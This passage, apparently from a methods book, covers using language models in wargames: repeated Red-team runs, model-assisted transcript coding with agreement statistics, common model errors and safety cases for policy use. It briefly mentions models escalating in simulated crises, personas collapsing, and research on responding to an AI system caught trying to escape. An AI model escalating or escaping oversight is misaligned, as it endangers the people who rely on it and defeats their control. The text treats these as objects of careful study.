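The control team can run a small version of these experiments on its own Red. In the Maravel game, the staff could start from the moment when Blue's second convoy approaches the cutters and play three turns, with Blue following a script. They decide beforehand what counts as escalation, for example Red firing before Blue does. Then they run the baseline 30 times and change one thing at a time. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

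| Version | Change from the baseline | Runs in which Red fires first |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Red must "end the dispute on its own terms" and writes its own orders | 6 of 30 |
| Goal | Red must "reach talks without losing face" | 1 of 30 |
| Menu | Red chooses from ten listed actions | 9 of 30 |
| Language | Red's model reasons in another language | 4 of 30 |
| Model | Another developer's model plays Red | 16 of 30 |
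| Umpire | Rulings make Red lose trade and allies when it uses force | 5 of 30 |

Many runs are necessary because a model's answer can change from one run to the next. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, reordering the options each time, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts.

Even 30 runs can reliably show only large effects. Against a baseline of 6, Red would have to fire first in about 15 runs before chance became an unlikely explanation, so only the change of model clearly stands out here. The drop from 6 to 1 under the gentler goal could be luck, and the staff should repeat both versions with more runs. With five comparisons, chance alone can produce an apparent effect nearly one time in four, so the staff should confirm any surprising result with a second set of runs before redesigning the game around it.

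Changing one thing at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination. Reasoning in Japanese made a large difference to Sonnet and almost none to GPT-5.2, so a team that tested languages only on GPT-5.2 would have concluded that language didn't matter. After testing single changes, the staff should combine the two that had the largest effects. Given what happened to GPT-5.2, they should also run one version without any deadline, which in the Maravel game means deleting the number of days of fuel the island has left.

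The routine also needs to check whether the model escalates too little. In one version, Blue's destroyers sink a cutter without warning. If Red still offers talks as if nothing had happened, its restraint in the baseline came from ignoring the situation. Two or three people who know Red's government should also play the same three turns without seeing the model's moves. They are too few to estimate how often people would escalate, but their reasons may reveal something the model overlooked, such as a coast guard captain's need for permission to fire.

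If Red's decision to shoot depends on which company's model the staff chose, the staff can't tell the sponsor that Red would probably shoot, but they can still let Blue practise against both versions. If the decision depends on the goal Red was given, the sponsor should see that goal next to the result, because the sponsor then needs to ask which goal Red's leaders actually have. The staff should rerun the baseline whenever the developer updates the model, since an update could change Red's behaviour between the rehearsal and the game.

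## Analysing game transcripts with a language model

After six turns of the Maravel game and a two-hour debrief, the staff have about 14 hours of recordings, or more than 100,000 words of talk. They also have the move sheets, the chat messages, the umpire's log and the observers' notes. The sponsor wants to know why Blue kept sending convoys after the second one failed. A language model can process this material in minutes, but the staff then have to find its errors.

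### From the sponsor's question to a finding

Before the game, analysts plan what data they will need. The U.S. Naval Postgraduate School's *The Data Collection and Management Plan* breaks a sponsor's issue into sub-issues, then questions, then individual items of data. Appleget and Cameron (2019), in *Data Collection for Analysis*, add that the plan should include when in the game each item will appear. For the Maravel sponsor, one question might be what would make Blue call off an escort. The first turn's move sheet should then give Blue's reason for ordering its destroyers not to fire first. If it doesn't, the staff can ask the players before they go home.

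During play, the U.S. Naval War College commonly puts two data collectors in each cell. They record the main points and why each seemed important, and each one's notes are a check on the other's. A recording captures more words, but the notes contain the judgement of someone who knew the subject and watched people speak.

After the game, the analysts code the material, which means labelling passages by theme. They choose some codes beforehand and add others as they read. In the process described in the college's handbook, they start with dozens of codes, reduce them to between four and seven categories, and group those into themes that answer the sponsor's questions. The report is due within two months. According to CNA's podcast episode *After the Wargame*, the analysis can reveal things that the players didn't notice.

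### The same work with a model

Software first turns the recordings into text and labels each speaker. If it wrongly attributes the facilitator's question "Would you fire if they rammed you?" to Blue's defence minister, she appears to be considering war. The staff also remove names and anything secret before they use an outside company's model. Beck, Cucinella and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts*, had to do this partly by hand for recordings of stroke patients and specialists designing equipment together.

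The staff then divide the transcript into statements and give the model a codebook, which defines each code and lists what to exclude. The entry for "threat" might cover any statement in which a speaker proposes or announces harm to the other side if it takes or fails to take some action. It would include "If they board again, we sink a cutter" and exclude the facilitator's questions and players' guesses about the other side's plans.

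For each statement, the model answers yes or no for each code, quotes the words that support a yes, and gives a short reason. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) used similar yes-or-no questions on players' messages, such as whether the sender was apologising or passing on information about another player. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), the model coded interviews one segment at a time so that people could trace every code to a passage.

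Once the transcripts are coded, the model can gather every passage about fuel, count how often each team raised the subject, and draft a report that supports each claim with a quotation.

Some of the model's analysis is easy to verify. A program can search the transcript for each quotation, and a person can listen to the recording to confirm who spoke. A reader can check one "threat" label in a few seconds, but has to read statements the model didn't mark to find out whether it missed any. A claim such as "Blue kept sending convoys to protect its reputation" is much harder to check, because someone has to read the whole discussion and weigh the players' reasons.

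Simulation results are easier to interpret than conversation, because a log entry recording that a missile hit a ship has one correct reading, while a minister's remark may have several. Dstl's *Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge* describes a six-month project in which a model running on local computers answered questions about simulated battles.

### What happened at Global 21

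The Naval War College tried AI tools for analysis in Global 21, the largest wargame in its history, which it ran for the commander of the US Pacific Fleet. More than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, November 2026) describes the experience.

As play went on, analysts uploaded the game's records to MAGE, a system the Air Force Wargaming Institute developed. MAGE searched the records for findings related to the research questions. The analysts kept these findings separate from their own and then compared the two. They also tried several language models on the college's gaming network.

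The tools could take in the records as the game produced them, organise evidence, find recurring themes and speed up some of the processing. But they often failed to identify which events mattered. Compton and colleagues found them "remarkably good at describing a wargame while remaining unreliable at analyzing one". A tool might report an action but miss its importance, especially if the effect appeared several turns later or depended on events elsewhere. In the Maravel game, for example, Red's order to block the tankers without boarding them might look minor until turn five, when Red's leaders cite it as proof that they never used force.

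The tools could summarise each file correctly and still fail to produce an accurate account of the game, because the records were inconsistent and scattered. Several adjudicators would describe the same engagement, one identifying a ship by its hull number and another by its name. A single decision might be split across a slide, a spreadsheet and an observer's notes.

It could also be unclear who had made a decision. While a combat simulation ran, a few players made minute-by-minute tactical choices on their commanders' behalf, and human analysts had to separate those choices from the commanders' own. A language model can't make that distinction if the transcript records only "Blue turned north".

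Compton and colleagues propose to fix this by recording the game more consistently as it is played. They want every cell to use the same identifier for each ship, and each decision to have a time-stamped record linking the player's reason to the outcome. Each observation should also show who recorded it and in what role. They point out that these changes would help human analysts now and give future tools a fairer test.

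The diagnosis is convincing, but they don't say how many findings the tools got right or missed. They also limit their conclusions to the tools on their network and the records they had, so Global 21 doesn't show what the best models of late 2026 could do with clean data. Panda and Reddie, who had been more optimistic that April, suggested using models to find patterns across teams and to spot moments when a player's stated reason didn't fit the decision. Those are narrower tasks than judging what mattered in a nine-day war, and a model may well be good at them.

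### Measuring agreement with a human coder

Suppose an analyst and a model label the same 100 statements by Blue's players. Each marks 20 as threats, with 12 in common.

| | Model: threat | Model: no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst: threat | 12 | 8 |
| Analyst: no threat | 8 | 72 |

They agree on 84 statements. That sounds good, but most statements aren't threats, so even two coders who each marked 20 at random would usually agree. Both would say "threat" 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "no threat" 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), for a chance agreement of 68 per cent. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how far the pair got from chance towards perfect agreement:

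κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, researchers call a kappa above about 0.6 "substantial". A model that never marked a threat would still agree with the analyst on 80 statements, but its kappa would be 0. For a sponsor worried about escalation, it matters more that the model missed 8 of the analyst's 20 threats.

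In real studies, agreement and kappa can be even further apart. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, had a model score interviews with mathematics teachers. On one theme it agreed with experts 93 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.20. This can happen when nearly every item belongs in one category. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of online posts about AI companions, gives this as the reason for its own high agreement and moderate kappas. The staff should therefore publish all four numbers in the table for each code.

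Matching totals are even weaker evidence. The analyst and the model both counted 20 threats here but disagreed about 8 of them. In *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026), a model found three topics in 10, 21 and 15 interviews, while an earlier human study had counted 9, 22 and 15. The model had only 23 of the original 30 interviews, so the close match was probably partly a coincidence.

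### How well models code

The quality of the instructions makes a large difference to how closely a model's scores match those of experts. Tang and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's scores for 60 interviews, on four themes each, with scores that two experts had agreed on. With a first-draft prompt, agreement (kappa) was 0.43. Refining the instructions on 12 other interviews raised it to 0.49, and also requiring the model to weigh the evidence in four steps raised it to 0.60. Adding the same four steps to the first-draft prompt lowered agreement from 0.43 to 0.36. Even the best version matched the experts on all four themes in fewer than half of the interviews.

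*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which coded conversations between users and AI models, also found that careful instructions helped. Six models agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91 with a full codebook, and 0.68 to 0.81 with an earlier set of rules. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) found that ChatGPT fell short of accepted standards without well-calibrated guidance.

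A clearer codebook also helps human coders agree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) coded texts from 14 political science studies themselves and had 13 models do the same. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two coders. One task was to decide whether a text dealt with an adversary's domestic politics. After they rewrote the codebook for this task, their agreement with one another rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed with them more, although two small models did worse.

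Across the 14 tasks, all but the oldest model agreed with the three people about as well as the people agreed with one another. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) found something similar when two people and a model sorted research papers by topic. The kappa between the two people was 0.62, and the model's kappas with them were 0.64 and 0.80.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human coders on quality alone. I doubt this conclusion extends to wargames. They acknowledge that they coded without training or practice, and a trained team would probably have agreed more. They also had only the text, whereas a wargame analyst may have been in the room during the game.

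Their more useful result is that the models disagreed about three times as much on texts that had divided people as on other texts. Staff can therefore run several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning that people should read the statement. Epstein's panel of model umpires produced no such warning, so staff should test the method on their own game's transcript before relying on it.

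Agreement also varies by code. In *Same violence, different answer* (2026), automated coders judged AI replies about coercive control of women. Their kappa with human coders was 0.91 for the overall outcome but 0.65 for whether a reply countered self-blame. In a wargame, a model may likewise agree well with human coders on "threat" but not on "losing confidence in an ally". Asking a model to predict which codes will produce disagreement is unlikely to help. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, three models ranked 17 codes by how well two readers would agree, but the rankings were so weakly related to actual agreement that chance could explain the relationship.

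### Errors to expect

Invented quotations are the easiest error to catch. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) found that all of a model's quotations came from the interviews, although the model had shortened one without being asked. Other researchers had reported fabricated quotations. Beck and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Hill and colleagues on healthcare focus groups, in which models invented material outright in 1.2 per cent of cases. The error rate rose to 12.4 per cent when the count included partial matches and facilitators' words that the models had wrongly coded.

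An exact quotation can also mislead. If Blue's minister says, "We could sink a cutter, but that would be madness," and a model quotes only the first half, a search of the transcript will still find a match.

Summaries tend to omit dissent. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), every model that summarised 1,000 opinions represented people who saw themselves as a minority less well than everyone else. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that the order of contributions also affects a summary. Suppose one of Blue's six players argues all day that Red wants a way out. The summary "Blue concluded that Red would not negotiate" correctly describes the team's decision, but leaves out the player who disagreed and may have been right. For each decision, the staff should ask the model for the strongest objection and who made it.

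A summary can also make a discussion tidier than it was. Blue may have sent a third convoy because time ran out before the players agreed on anything else, even if the summary describes it as a policy of steady pressure. In Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), the Australian practitioner James Moorhouse finds that the moments when players dismiss a Red move with "that would never happen" are often among the most useful of the day. He thinks they reach the report only if a person writes them down.

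Moorhouse also notes that a transcript can show that someone stopped talking, but not that their boss was sitting next to them. Transcripts also easily lose sarcasm and hesitation. Divergent Options' *Assessing Wargame Effectiveness* charts positive emotion in a game's transcripts by team and round, but such a chart wouldn't explain why someone went quiet. Data collectors should note where people sat, who went quiet and which remarks were jokes.

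Finally, a model may infer a player's reasons from the outcome. Blue's second convoy turned back because the die showed 9 and Blue needed 10. A model that has read the whole record could write that Blue "underestimated Red's resolve". Had the die shown 10, it might have praised Blue's judgement of Red, even though the players' reasoning would have been the same. People make this mistake too, but staff can easily prevent it in a model by having it code each discussion before showing it the ruling. If a model wrote Red's moves or the rulings, a different model should do the analysis, since the first may favour its own text.

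### Summaries during play

The ITEC conference talk *Applying artificial intelligence techniques to improve wargaming design and delivery* (2025) proposed using language models to summarise a game in real time. This extends what analysts already do at the Naval War College, where the lead analyst often meets the note-takers each evening and can ask for changes to the game if it isn't producing the data the sponsor needs.

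A mistaken summary can influence later turns in ways that seem to confirm it. Suppose the model's summary of turn two lists insurance as Blue's main worry, when the players mentioned it only briefly. The control team responds with another inject about insurers, Blue's players spend turn three on insurance, and the final report lists it as the game's dominant subject. Players who read a summary of their own argument may also start to repeat the summary's version of it.

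The safest use during play is to check for gaps, such as Red's failure to explain why its cutters may not board. The staff should keep early findings away from the players and from whoever writes the injects, and should log each summary, who read it and what they changed afterwards. Global 21's separate lists stopped the tool's findings from influencing the analysts' own, but either list could still have affected play if it reached the control team. The Marine Corps tournament avoids this problem because players question its review tool only after a battle.

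### Leaving room for the unexpected

Fixing the codebook before the game makes the counts consistent and stops analysts from adjusting the codes to fit the answer they want. It also limits what they can find. Suppose Blue's players keep worrying that tanker crews will refuse to sail. If the codebook has entries for fuel, insurance and threats but none for crews, the model may file these remarks under insurance or leave them uncoded. The sponsor would then not learn that the convoys depended on a few dozen civilian sailors.

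Before the main coding, an analyst should read one full turn from each team without the codebook and write down what seems important. The model can separately list passages that don't fit any code. The staff then add the new codes, freeze the codebook and have the model code the whole transcript again. They should test the final version on statements that nobody used to develop it, and the report should say which codes they added after play.

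### A checking plan

This plan assumes that Blue's side of the transcript has about 1,000 statements. Red's side needs the same checks, because otherwise a difference between the teams might come from the model's errors.

| Check | Amount | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker labels | 100 random statements, compared with the recording | If none is wrong, the true error rate is probably below 3 per cent |
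| Quotations | All of them by program, and every one in the report by a person | Whether the words are real and the context supports them |
| Common codes | 200 random statements, coded by two people who haven't seen the model's labels | How often the model agrees with people, and they with each other |
| Rare codes | Everything the model marked, plus 200 statements it didn't | False alarms, and some of the misses |
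| Omissions | One full turn per team, which an analyst summarises before reading the model's version | Events and objections that the model left out |
| Main findings | The whole discussion behind each one | Whether other passages contradict it |

Two hundred statements give only a rough estimate. If 40 of them are threats and the model finds 24, its true success rate could be from about 45 to 74 per cent. The estimate is even rougher for rare codes. If the model marks 15 statements about abandoning Maravel, and people find no others in a sample of 200 unmarked ones, the model could still have missed about a dozen. If the finding matters, someone should read every discussion in which the subject might have come up.

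Researchers often oversample rare codes to get enough examples, as *Same violence, different answer* did in its check of 542 replies. They then need to reweight the results. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) warns that a kappa from a half-and-half sample doesn't describe the full set of texts. Suppose the model marks 200 of Blue's 1,000 statements as threats, and an analyst checks 50 marked and 50 unmarked ones. She finds 30 real threats in the first group and 5 in the second, so the model missed 5 of the 35 threats in the sample, or 14 per cent. But each marked statement in the sample represents 4 in the transcript, and each unmarked one represents 16. The reweighted estimate is 120 threats found and 80 missed, a miss rate of 40 per cent.

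Some statements will remain ambiguous however carefully people define the code. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range, found by counting every ambiguous case first as "no" and then as "yes". If 150 of Blue's 1,000 statements are clearly threats and another 100 might be, the share is between 15 and 25 per cent. If Red's range is 20 to 28 per cent, the two ranges overlap, so the analyst can't say that threats made up a larger share of Red's statements.

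A model that misses 40 per cent of the threats in game transcripts is unsuitable for counting them, but an analyst can still use it to find passages to read. She should search the transcripts herself for threats the model missed before telling the sponsor that Blue's players never considered firing first.

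## Using the results in policy, including policy on AI

The sponsor of the Maravel game will probably repeat one sentence from the report in a meeting: "We gamed this, and escorted convoys fail." That sentence omits the two-point adjustment that turned back the second convoy.

Games run by people reach policy in the same shortened form. *From the Editors* (2021), the introduction to an issue of the Journal of Advanced Military Studies, reports that the commandant of the US Marine Corps credited wargames with helping to convince him that modest changes to the Corps would not be enough. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2024), a political blog, quotes a commentary on a game in which members of Congress tried to deter China. Think-tank staff played China, and a think-tank facilitator ruled on the moves. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, said the game revealed a need to "arm Taiwan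 to the teeth". His committee was then considering a multibillion-dollar aid package for Taiwan. The commentary calls Gallagher a China hawk, so the game may only have given him another argument for what he already believed. In the podcast episode *Can War Games Predict Wars?* (2026), Schneider and Kofman discuss why games so often confirm what their sponsors think.

### Recognising threats

Charles Edward Gehrke argues in the Naval War College Review that people have judged wargames by the wrong standard for more than a century. The naval blogger CDR Salamander (2026) quotes the article at length in *The Use and Abuse of War Games*. Gehrke says institutions expect forecasts and lose enthusiasm when the games fail to predict the next war, until somebody rediscovers the method. He thinks players gain practice in recognising threats, because they learn why a situation looks dangerous to each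 side and how others may respond to it. In his view, a game succeeds if it exposes a fear nobody had noticed or an assumption nobody had examined, whether or not later events match its scenario.

In the Maravel game, Blue's officials might discover that Red's players took the escort for the start of a landing. The ministry could then ask its embassy whether Red's real cabinet would see the escort the same way, which the game can't establish. It might also have a reason to announce the escort's orders in advance.

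Gehrke's standard is easier to meet than it looks, because almost every game surprises someone. The surprise may come from a bad ruling. If cutters can't really block three tankers, the players who were shocked to see it happen have learned something false. Some games are also more useful than the standard implies. Grierson's finding in 1905 that the British Army would take 34 days to reach the fighting was close to a forecast, and staff officers could check it against shipping timetables. Such checks are often possible for a game's claims about distances and stocks, but mostly not for its claims about what a government will choose.

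The dispute over Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive shows how hard it is to judge a game by what happened next. Halstead's *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars* cites a Washington Post report that US officers ran eight tabletop games to test the plans, and Ukrainian officials later dismissed them because war "doesn't work like that now". Wargamers replied that this criticism ignored the context of the games. An operation can fail after a good game if commanders change the plan or ignore a warning from the game.

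If, as Gehrke argues, the main product of a wargame is a change in the players' thinking, a game played entirely by models has no human players whose thinking could change. It can then be useful only through its report, whose readers never had to make the decisions.

### Ten thousand runs

Suppose the staff play the quarantine scenario 10,000 times with models in every role, and Red backs down in 6,200 of those games. The usual 95 per cent interval is 61 to 63 per cent, which is narrower than a typical election poll's, but it describes only how often this model backs down when given these prompts.

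Let p be that rate, n the number of runs, and b the typical gap between the model's rate and the real government's, if a government can be said to have one. The typical error of the estimate is then

√(b² + p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows b for any real government. If it is 20 percentage points, an invented but plausible figure, the typical error is 25 points after 10 runs, 21 after 100 and 20 after 10,000. Almost all the improvement comes from the first 100 runs. The next 9,900 make the result look more scientific but barely reduce the error.

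Rivera and colleagues warned in 2024 that only limited extrapolation from such games is possible. Large numbers of runs are still useful for finding which assumption changes the result and for turning up rare events. If tanker crews refuse to sail in 40 of 10,000 runs, the 0.4 per cent figure is worthless as a probability, but somebody should ask the seafarers' unions whether crews might refuse.

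### The case for cheaper games

The strongest argument for automation is that without it, planners often run only one wargame or none. Appleget, Kline and Burks calculate that a military plan with three friendly courses of action needs six wargames, and needs them again once the plan is more than a year old. In practice, a plan gets at most one, which tests the commander's favourite course of action against the enemy's most likely one. The alternatives that might have shown the favourite to be a mistake go untested. ARI's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), from an American AI policy group, adds that the present system can't repeat games fast enough to prepare leaders for crises that involve AI.

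CSIS makes the fullest case for using language models to run more wargames. A typical government wargame costs from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and often becomes too expensive to be allowed to fail. Its designers tend to choose the worst terrain and the most frightening enemy, so every path through the game leads to war. With simulated players and cheaply written scenarios, an analyst could run several games for the price of one and start each from a different situation. The sponsor could then learn, as it could not from a single game, that Blue's escort works when the crisis begins with a fishing dispute but fails when it begins with a mobilised army.

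The same essay argues that cheap games would be more open. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office found barriers to accessing wargame data and no standard education for wargamers in the military services. Reports often describe the scenario and the moves but give little detail about method. If designers published their prompts and labelled data, outsiders could repeat a game, change an assumption and dispute the conclusion. Academics and ordinary citizens could also run their own games. A critic of Gallagher's game could have rerun it with a different umpire and different players for China to see whether Taiwan still needed the weapons.

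Wargame personas now take much less time to build. Hogan and Brennen quote a progress report on RAND's automated wargame whose writers expected to spend most of 1984 building fewer than six personas from prose descriptions. The staff of the Maravel game can write six in an afternoon.

CSIS's essay is less convincing on whether simulated players resemble the people they replace. It cites studies in which synthetic data matched the response patterns of human subpopulations, but a population's average answer is very different from one minister's choice under pressure. One of its three authors also works for Scale AI, which sells AI services to governments, though the essay states that games can't predict the future.

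Easy repetition also lets a sponsor keep running games until one gives the result it wants. If a game has one chance in five of supporting the purchase a sponsor wants, a sponsor who runs ten games has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one that does (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The staff can guard against this by writing down before play how many games they will run, and then reporting them all. Publishing the prompts also helps, because a critic can repeat the one favourable game and see how often it supports the purchase.

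### No policy without a safety case

*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues that no wargame enabled by a language model should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. Matlin and colleagues were less strict in their 2025 survey, in which they expected models to surpass human experts at strategic planning one day and offered recommendations for deploying them in wargames.

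The paper names five ways in which such games fail. In the Maravel game they might look like this.

Decision laundering would happen if ministers who had already decided on escorts commissioned a game and then presented their choice as its finding. They could avoid defending the decision, and a committee couldn't question the model. Something similar can happen without bad faith. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn that political choices can become hidden in a system's design, where commanders no longer see them as choices. The line in Red's prompt saying that its leaders won't fire first is such a choice.

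Adjudication opacity means that nobody can work out why the convoy turned back. Logged reasons reduce the problem but don't remove it.

Role collapse could take two forms. One model might play Red, rule on Red's moves and summarise the game, which would remove the checks that separate roles should provide. Or the model playing Red might drop its persona and negotiate with Blue as a helpful assistant, much as Snow Globe's personas drifted towards diplomacy when they ran on a small model.

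Escalation through adjudication is the least obvious of the five. Red orders its cutters to block the tankers. The umpire model describes a collision that kills three sailors, though neither team chose violence, and Blue retaliates. Matlin points out that in these games the model's language determines both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the game. The staff can catch the problem by comparing each order with the umpire's account of what followed.

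A failure of strategic imagination is the hardest kind to detect, because the evidence is a move that never appears. Across a thousand runs, a Red team played by the model blockades, inspects and negotiates, but never buys the shipping company. A sponsor could easily take that absence as a sign that the option is unlikely.

Matlin argues that ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety in these settings, and that the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test the AI agents that may influence decisions. The reasoning about tests is sound. If an AI adviser even once recommends firing on an unarmed ship, the staff have found a fault. If it never does so in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be about 0.3 per cent in those scenarios, and the rate in a crisis the staff didn't think of would be unknown.

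### What an auditor could check

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a safety case for a wargame, the developer would have to say how the sponsor may use the results and why the known failures won't mislead anyone who keeps to those uses.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) defines a claim as auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records an auditor can obtain and who wrote them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. For the Maravel game, one claim might be: "In all 42 rulings of the May game, the model moved the modifier by two points at most, and the lead umpire approved the odds before the roll." The policy is version 3 of the game's rulebook, and the records are the model's replies, the umpire's signed approvals and the time-stamped rolls.

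One authenticated ruling with a three-point adjustment would contradict the claim. A missing approval would contradict it only if the file of approvals is complete, because otherwise the umpire may have approved the odds and the staff may have lost the page. The paper borrows auditors' distinction between occurrence (whether the recorded events happened) and completeness (whether every event was recorded). A log can describe each ruling it contains accurately and still omit a turn that the staff replayed.

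These checks cover procedure. They can't show that Red would really turn a convoy back, and nobody has the evidence that a safety case for telling a minister this would need. Read strictly, Matlin's rule therefore bars using any current game with a model as umpire to estimate an adversary's choices, which seems right. But the rule as worded also covers Global 21, where analysts only tried AI tools on the records and kept the tools' findings separate from their own. Requiring a full safety case for that would be excessive.

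The rule also has trouble with ideas that can be checked outside the game. If a run suggests that insurers might withdraw cover, an official can ask some insurers. Their answers are then the evidence, so the model's reliability no longer matters.

A defence ministry that demanded a safety case now would also have few people qualified to reject a bad one, because safety cases are routine in some industries but new for advanced AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on safety cases for AI alignment and notes that none of it had gone through formal peer review.

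### Would a human game pass?

Wargames run without AI can also mislead policymakers. In Millennium Challenge, an American exercise of 2002, Red's surprise attack sank much of Blue's fleet. Washingtonian magazine recounts that the organisers refloated the ships, returned the dead to play and barred Red from further unexpected tactics. Red's commander quit in protest, and Blue won the second round easily. Anybody who cited that victory as evidence for Blue's concepts would be passing off a decision as a result of the game. Human umpires can also be opaque, and human planners also fail to imagine some possibilities.

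So it would be odd to hold a game to Matlin's standard only because it used a language model. But three differences justify examining a model more closely.

A popular model can repeat the same mistake in every ministry that uses it, whereas a human umpire's mistake affects only the games she runs. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this algorithmic monoculture and worry that allies who share a model will share its blind spots. Their article also cites research on deference to machines, in which operators accepted between 60 and 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when these were demonstrably wrong. That range can't apply to every system, and the article doesn't connect it with wargames, but it gives reason to doubt that a minister would spot a bad ruling.

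Finally, a model's report reads like a colleague's. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, observes that officials know to evaluate a risk score, but a well-written analysis looks like their ordinary correspondence. It cites experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

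### Games about AI

Wargames now inform AI policy in two ways. Researchers put models in simulated crises to learn how the models behave, and people play the roles of governments and AI companies to explore how an AI crisis might go.

The escalation experiments have already informed policy advice. Stanford HAI, a university institute, published a policy brief on the study by Rivera and colleagues, advising policymakers to be cautious about proposals to use language models in military and foreign policy decisions. That advice holds up well. The brief also notes that the most escalatory model was the only one without training on human feedback, and concludes that this underscores the importance of alignment techniques. This conclusion is weaker, because that model, GPT-4-Base, may simply have lost track of the game, and a reader who had the log would hesitate to draw a lesson about training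 from its behaviour.

In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Rautenbach uses the same results, from simulated nuclear games, as evidence that AI's influence on human leaders could be aggressive and escalatory. Models controlled the countries in those games, so the games didn't measure what happens when a person hears a model's advice and can refuse it.

To choose a remedy, officials need to know why a model escalated, not only that it did. If the cause lies in the training texts, developers have to fix it. If it lies in the goal that the designers gave Red, as League and Dawson suspect, a defence ministry could do more by controlling how its staff instruct a model. If an umpire's formula rewarded force, the experiment may have no bearing on AI regulation.

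The best-known games about AI companies and governments have relied on people rather than language models. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, teams representing states and companies compete to develop advanced AI. Its designers' 2024 account draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games, and it describes how races can be destabilising and how hard international agreements are to keep. Because the umpires were also the analysts, the findings would reflect any expectation that races end badly if the umpires had ruled accordingly. Nothing shows that this happened, but 43 games with the same designers can't rule it out.

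The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, named wargames among the inputs to *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. In the group's tabletop exercise, people play the governments, the companies and the AI systems. RAND has put participants in the role of senior US security officials facing a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks, and used the discussions to draw lessons about preparedness. In the versions these groups had described publicly by 2025, people facilitated and interpreted the play. According to those accounts, the games contributed to a scenario and research reports and helped educate the players. The accounts don't link any law or regulation to the games.

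Epstein's exercise on the break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest case of a game about AI in which models made the rulings, and it shows how closely an umpire can be tied to the parties. The judges were models from Anthropic and Google, both rivals of OpenAI, and they ruled on moves by OpenAI and its rivals. The script did prevent them from judging play produced by their own developers' models. One published finding from the exercise rests on only 15 rulings.

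It is conjecture that a model favours its developer in such a ruling. The evidence that some models prefer their own text concerns style, not loyalty to a company. A model could also be biased against its developer, which might have trained it to be scrupulous about criticising the company. The staff could easily test for bias by taking 40 moves, submitting each under the names of three real laboratories and as "Laboratory A", and comparing the odds. They should also change details that identify the company, because a model may recognise OpenAI in a story about July 2026 under any name.

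Shared assumptions are a more likely source of trouble. Suppose a model helps to write a scenario in which AI research speeds up tenfold within a year. The same model then rules that a six-month pause lets a rival win, and writes a summary for the sponsor that concludes pauses are dangerous. All three steps depend on the tenfold figure, which no player debated. Epstein's exercise handled one such assumption better. Its three standards of evidence differed on whether the characters would accept an AI system's written reasoning as proof of its intentions, so a sponsor could see which findings depended on that choice.

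Designers of a wargame about a blockade can draw on a long history of blockades. There have been no previous races to build superhuman AI, so nobody can test an umpire's judgment of how one would end against past outcomes. Researchers can still check parts of a scenario against past events, such as how soon companies disclosed security breaches or how long regulators took to obtain records.

Valentine (2026), in *Wargames inform present policy, not future incident response*, sensibly concludes from this lack of precedent that wargames are useful when they inform decisions people face now. His example is *AI 2040*, which he describes as a wargame made to generate policy proposals. Researchers had written in 2024 about what to do after catching an AI system trying to escape, but Valentine doubts that this helped anybody deal with the incidents of 2026, since by then the investigators had direct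 evidence. He slightly understates the value of preparation, because investigators can only search logs that somebody had earlier decided to keep. But whether to keep logs is itself a present decision, and a game that leads a company to keep them for longer is of some use even if its plot was wrong.

### Before anyone cites the result

What a sponsor should ask for depends on what the result is for.

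| Use | What the sponsor may say | What the sponsor should have first |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | "Our officers practised deciding under a blockade" | An instructor who read the rulings, and a debrief that corrected invented facts |
| Exploring | "The game raised a possibility we hadn't considered" | The log, a repeat run, a second model's rulings, and a check of the idea outside the game |
| Advising | "This evidence supports escorting the tankers, under these assumptions" | All of the above, an adjudication statement, a blind human audit, every run reported, results under several versions of Red's goals, and an independent reviewer with access to the records |

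The Army War College's seminars belong in the first row. The danger is that someone later treats a result as if it belonged in another row, for instance when a student who lost three destroyers to a model's ruling cites the loss in a staff paper two years later. Instructors can prevent some of this by marking the reports as fiction.

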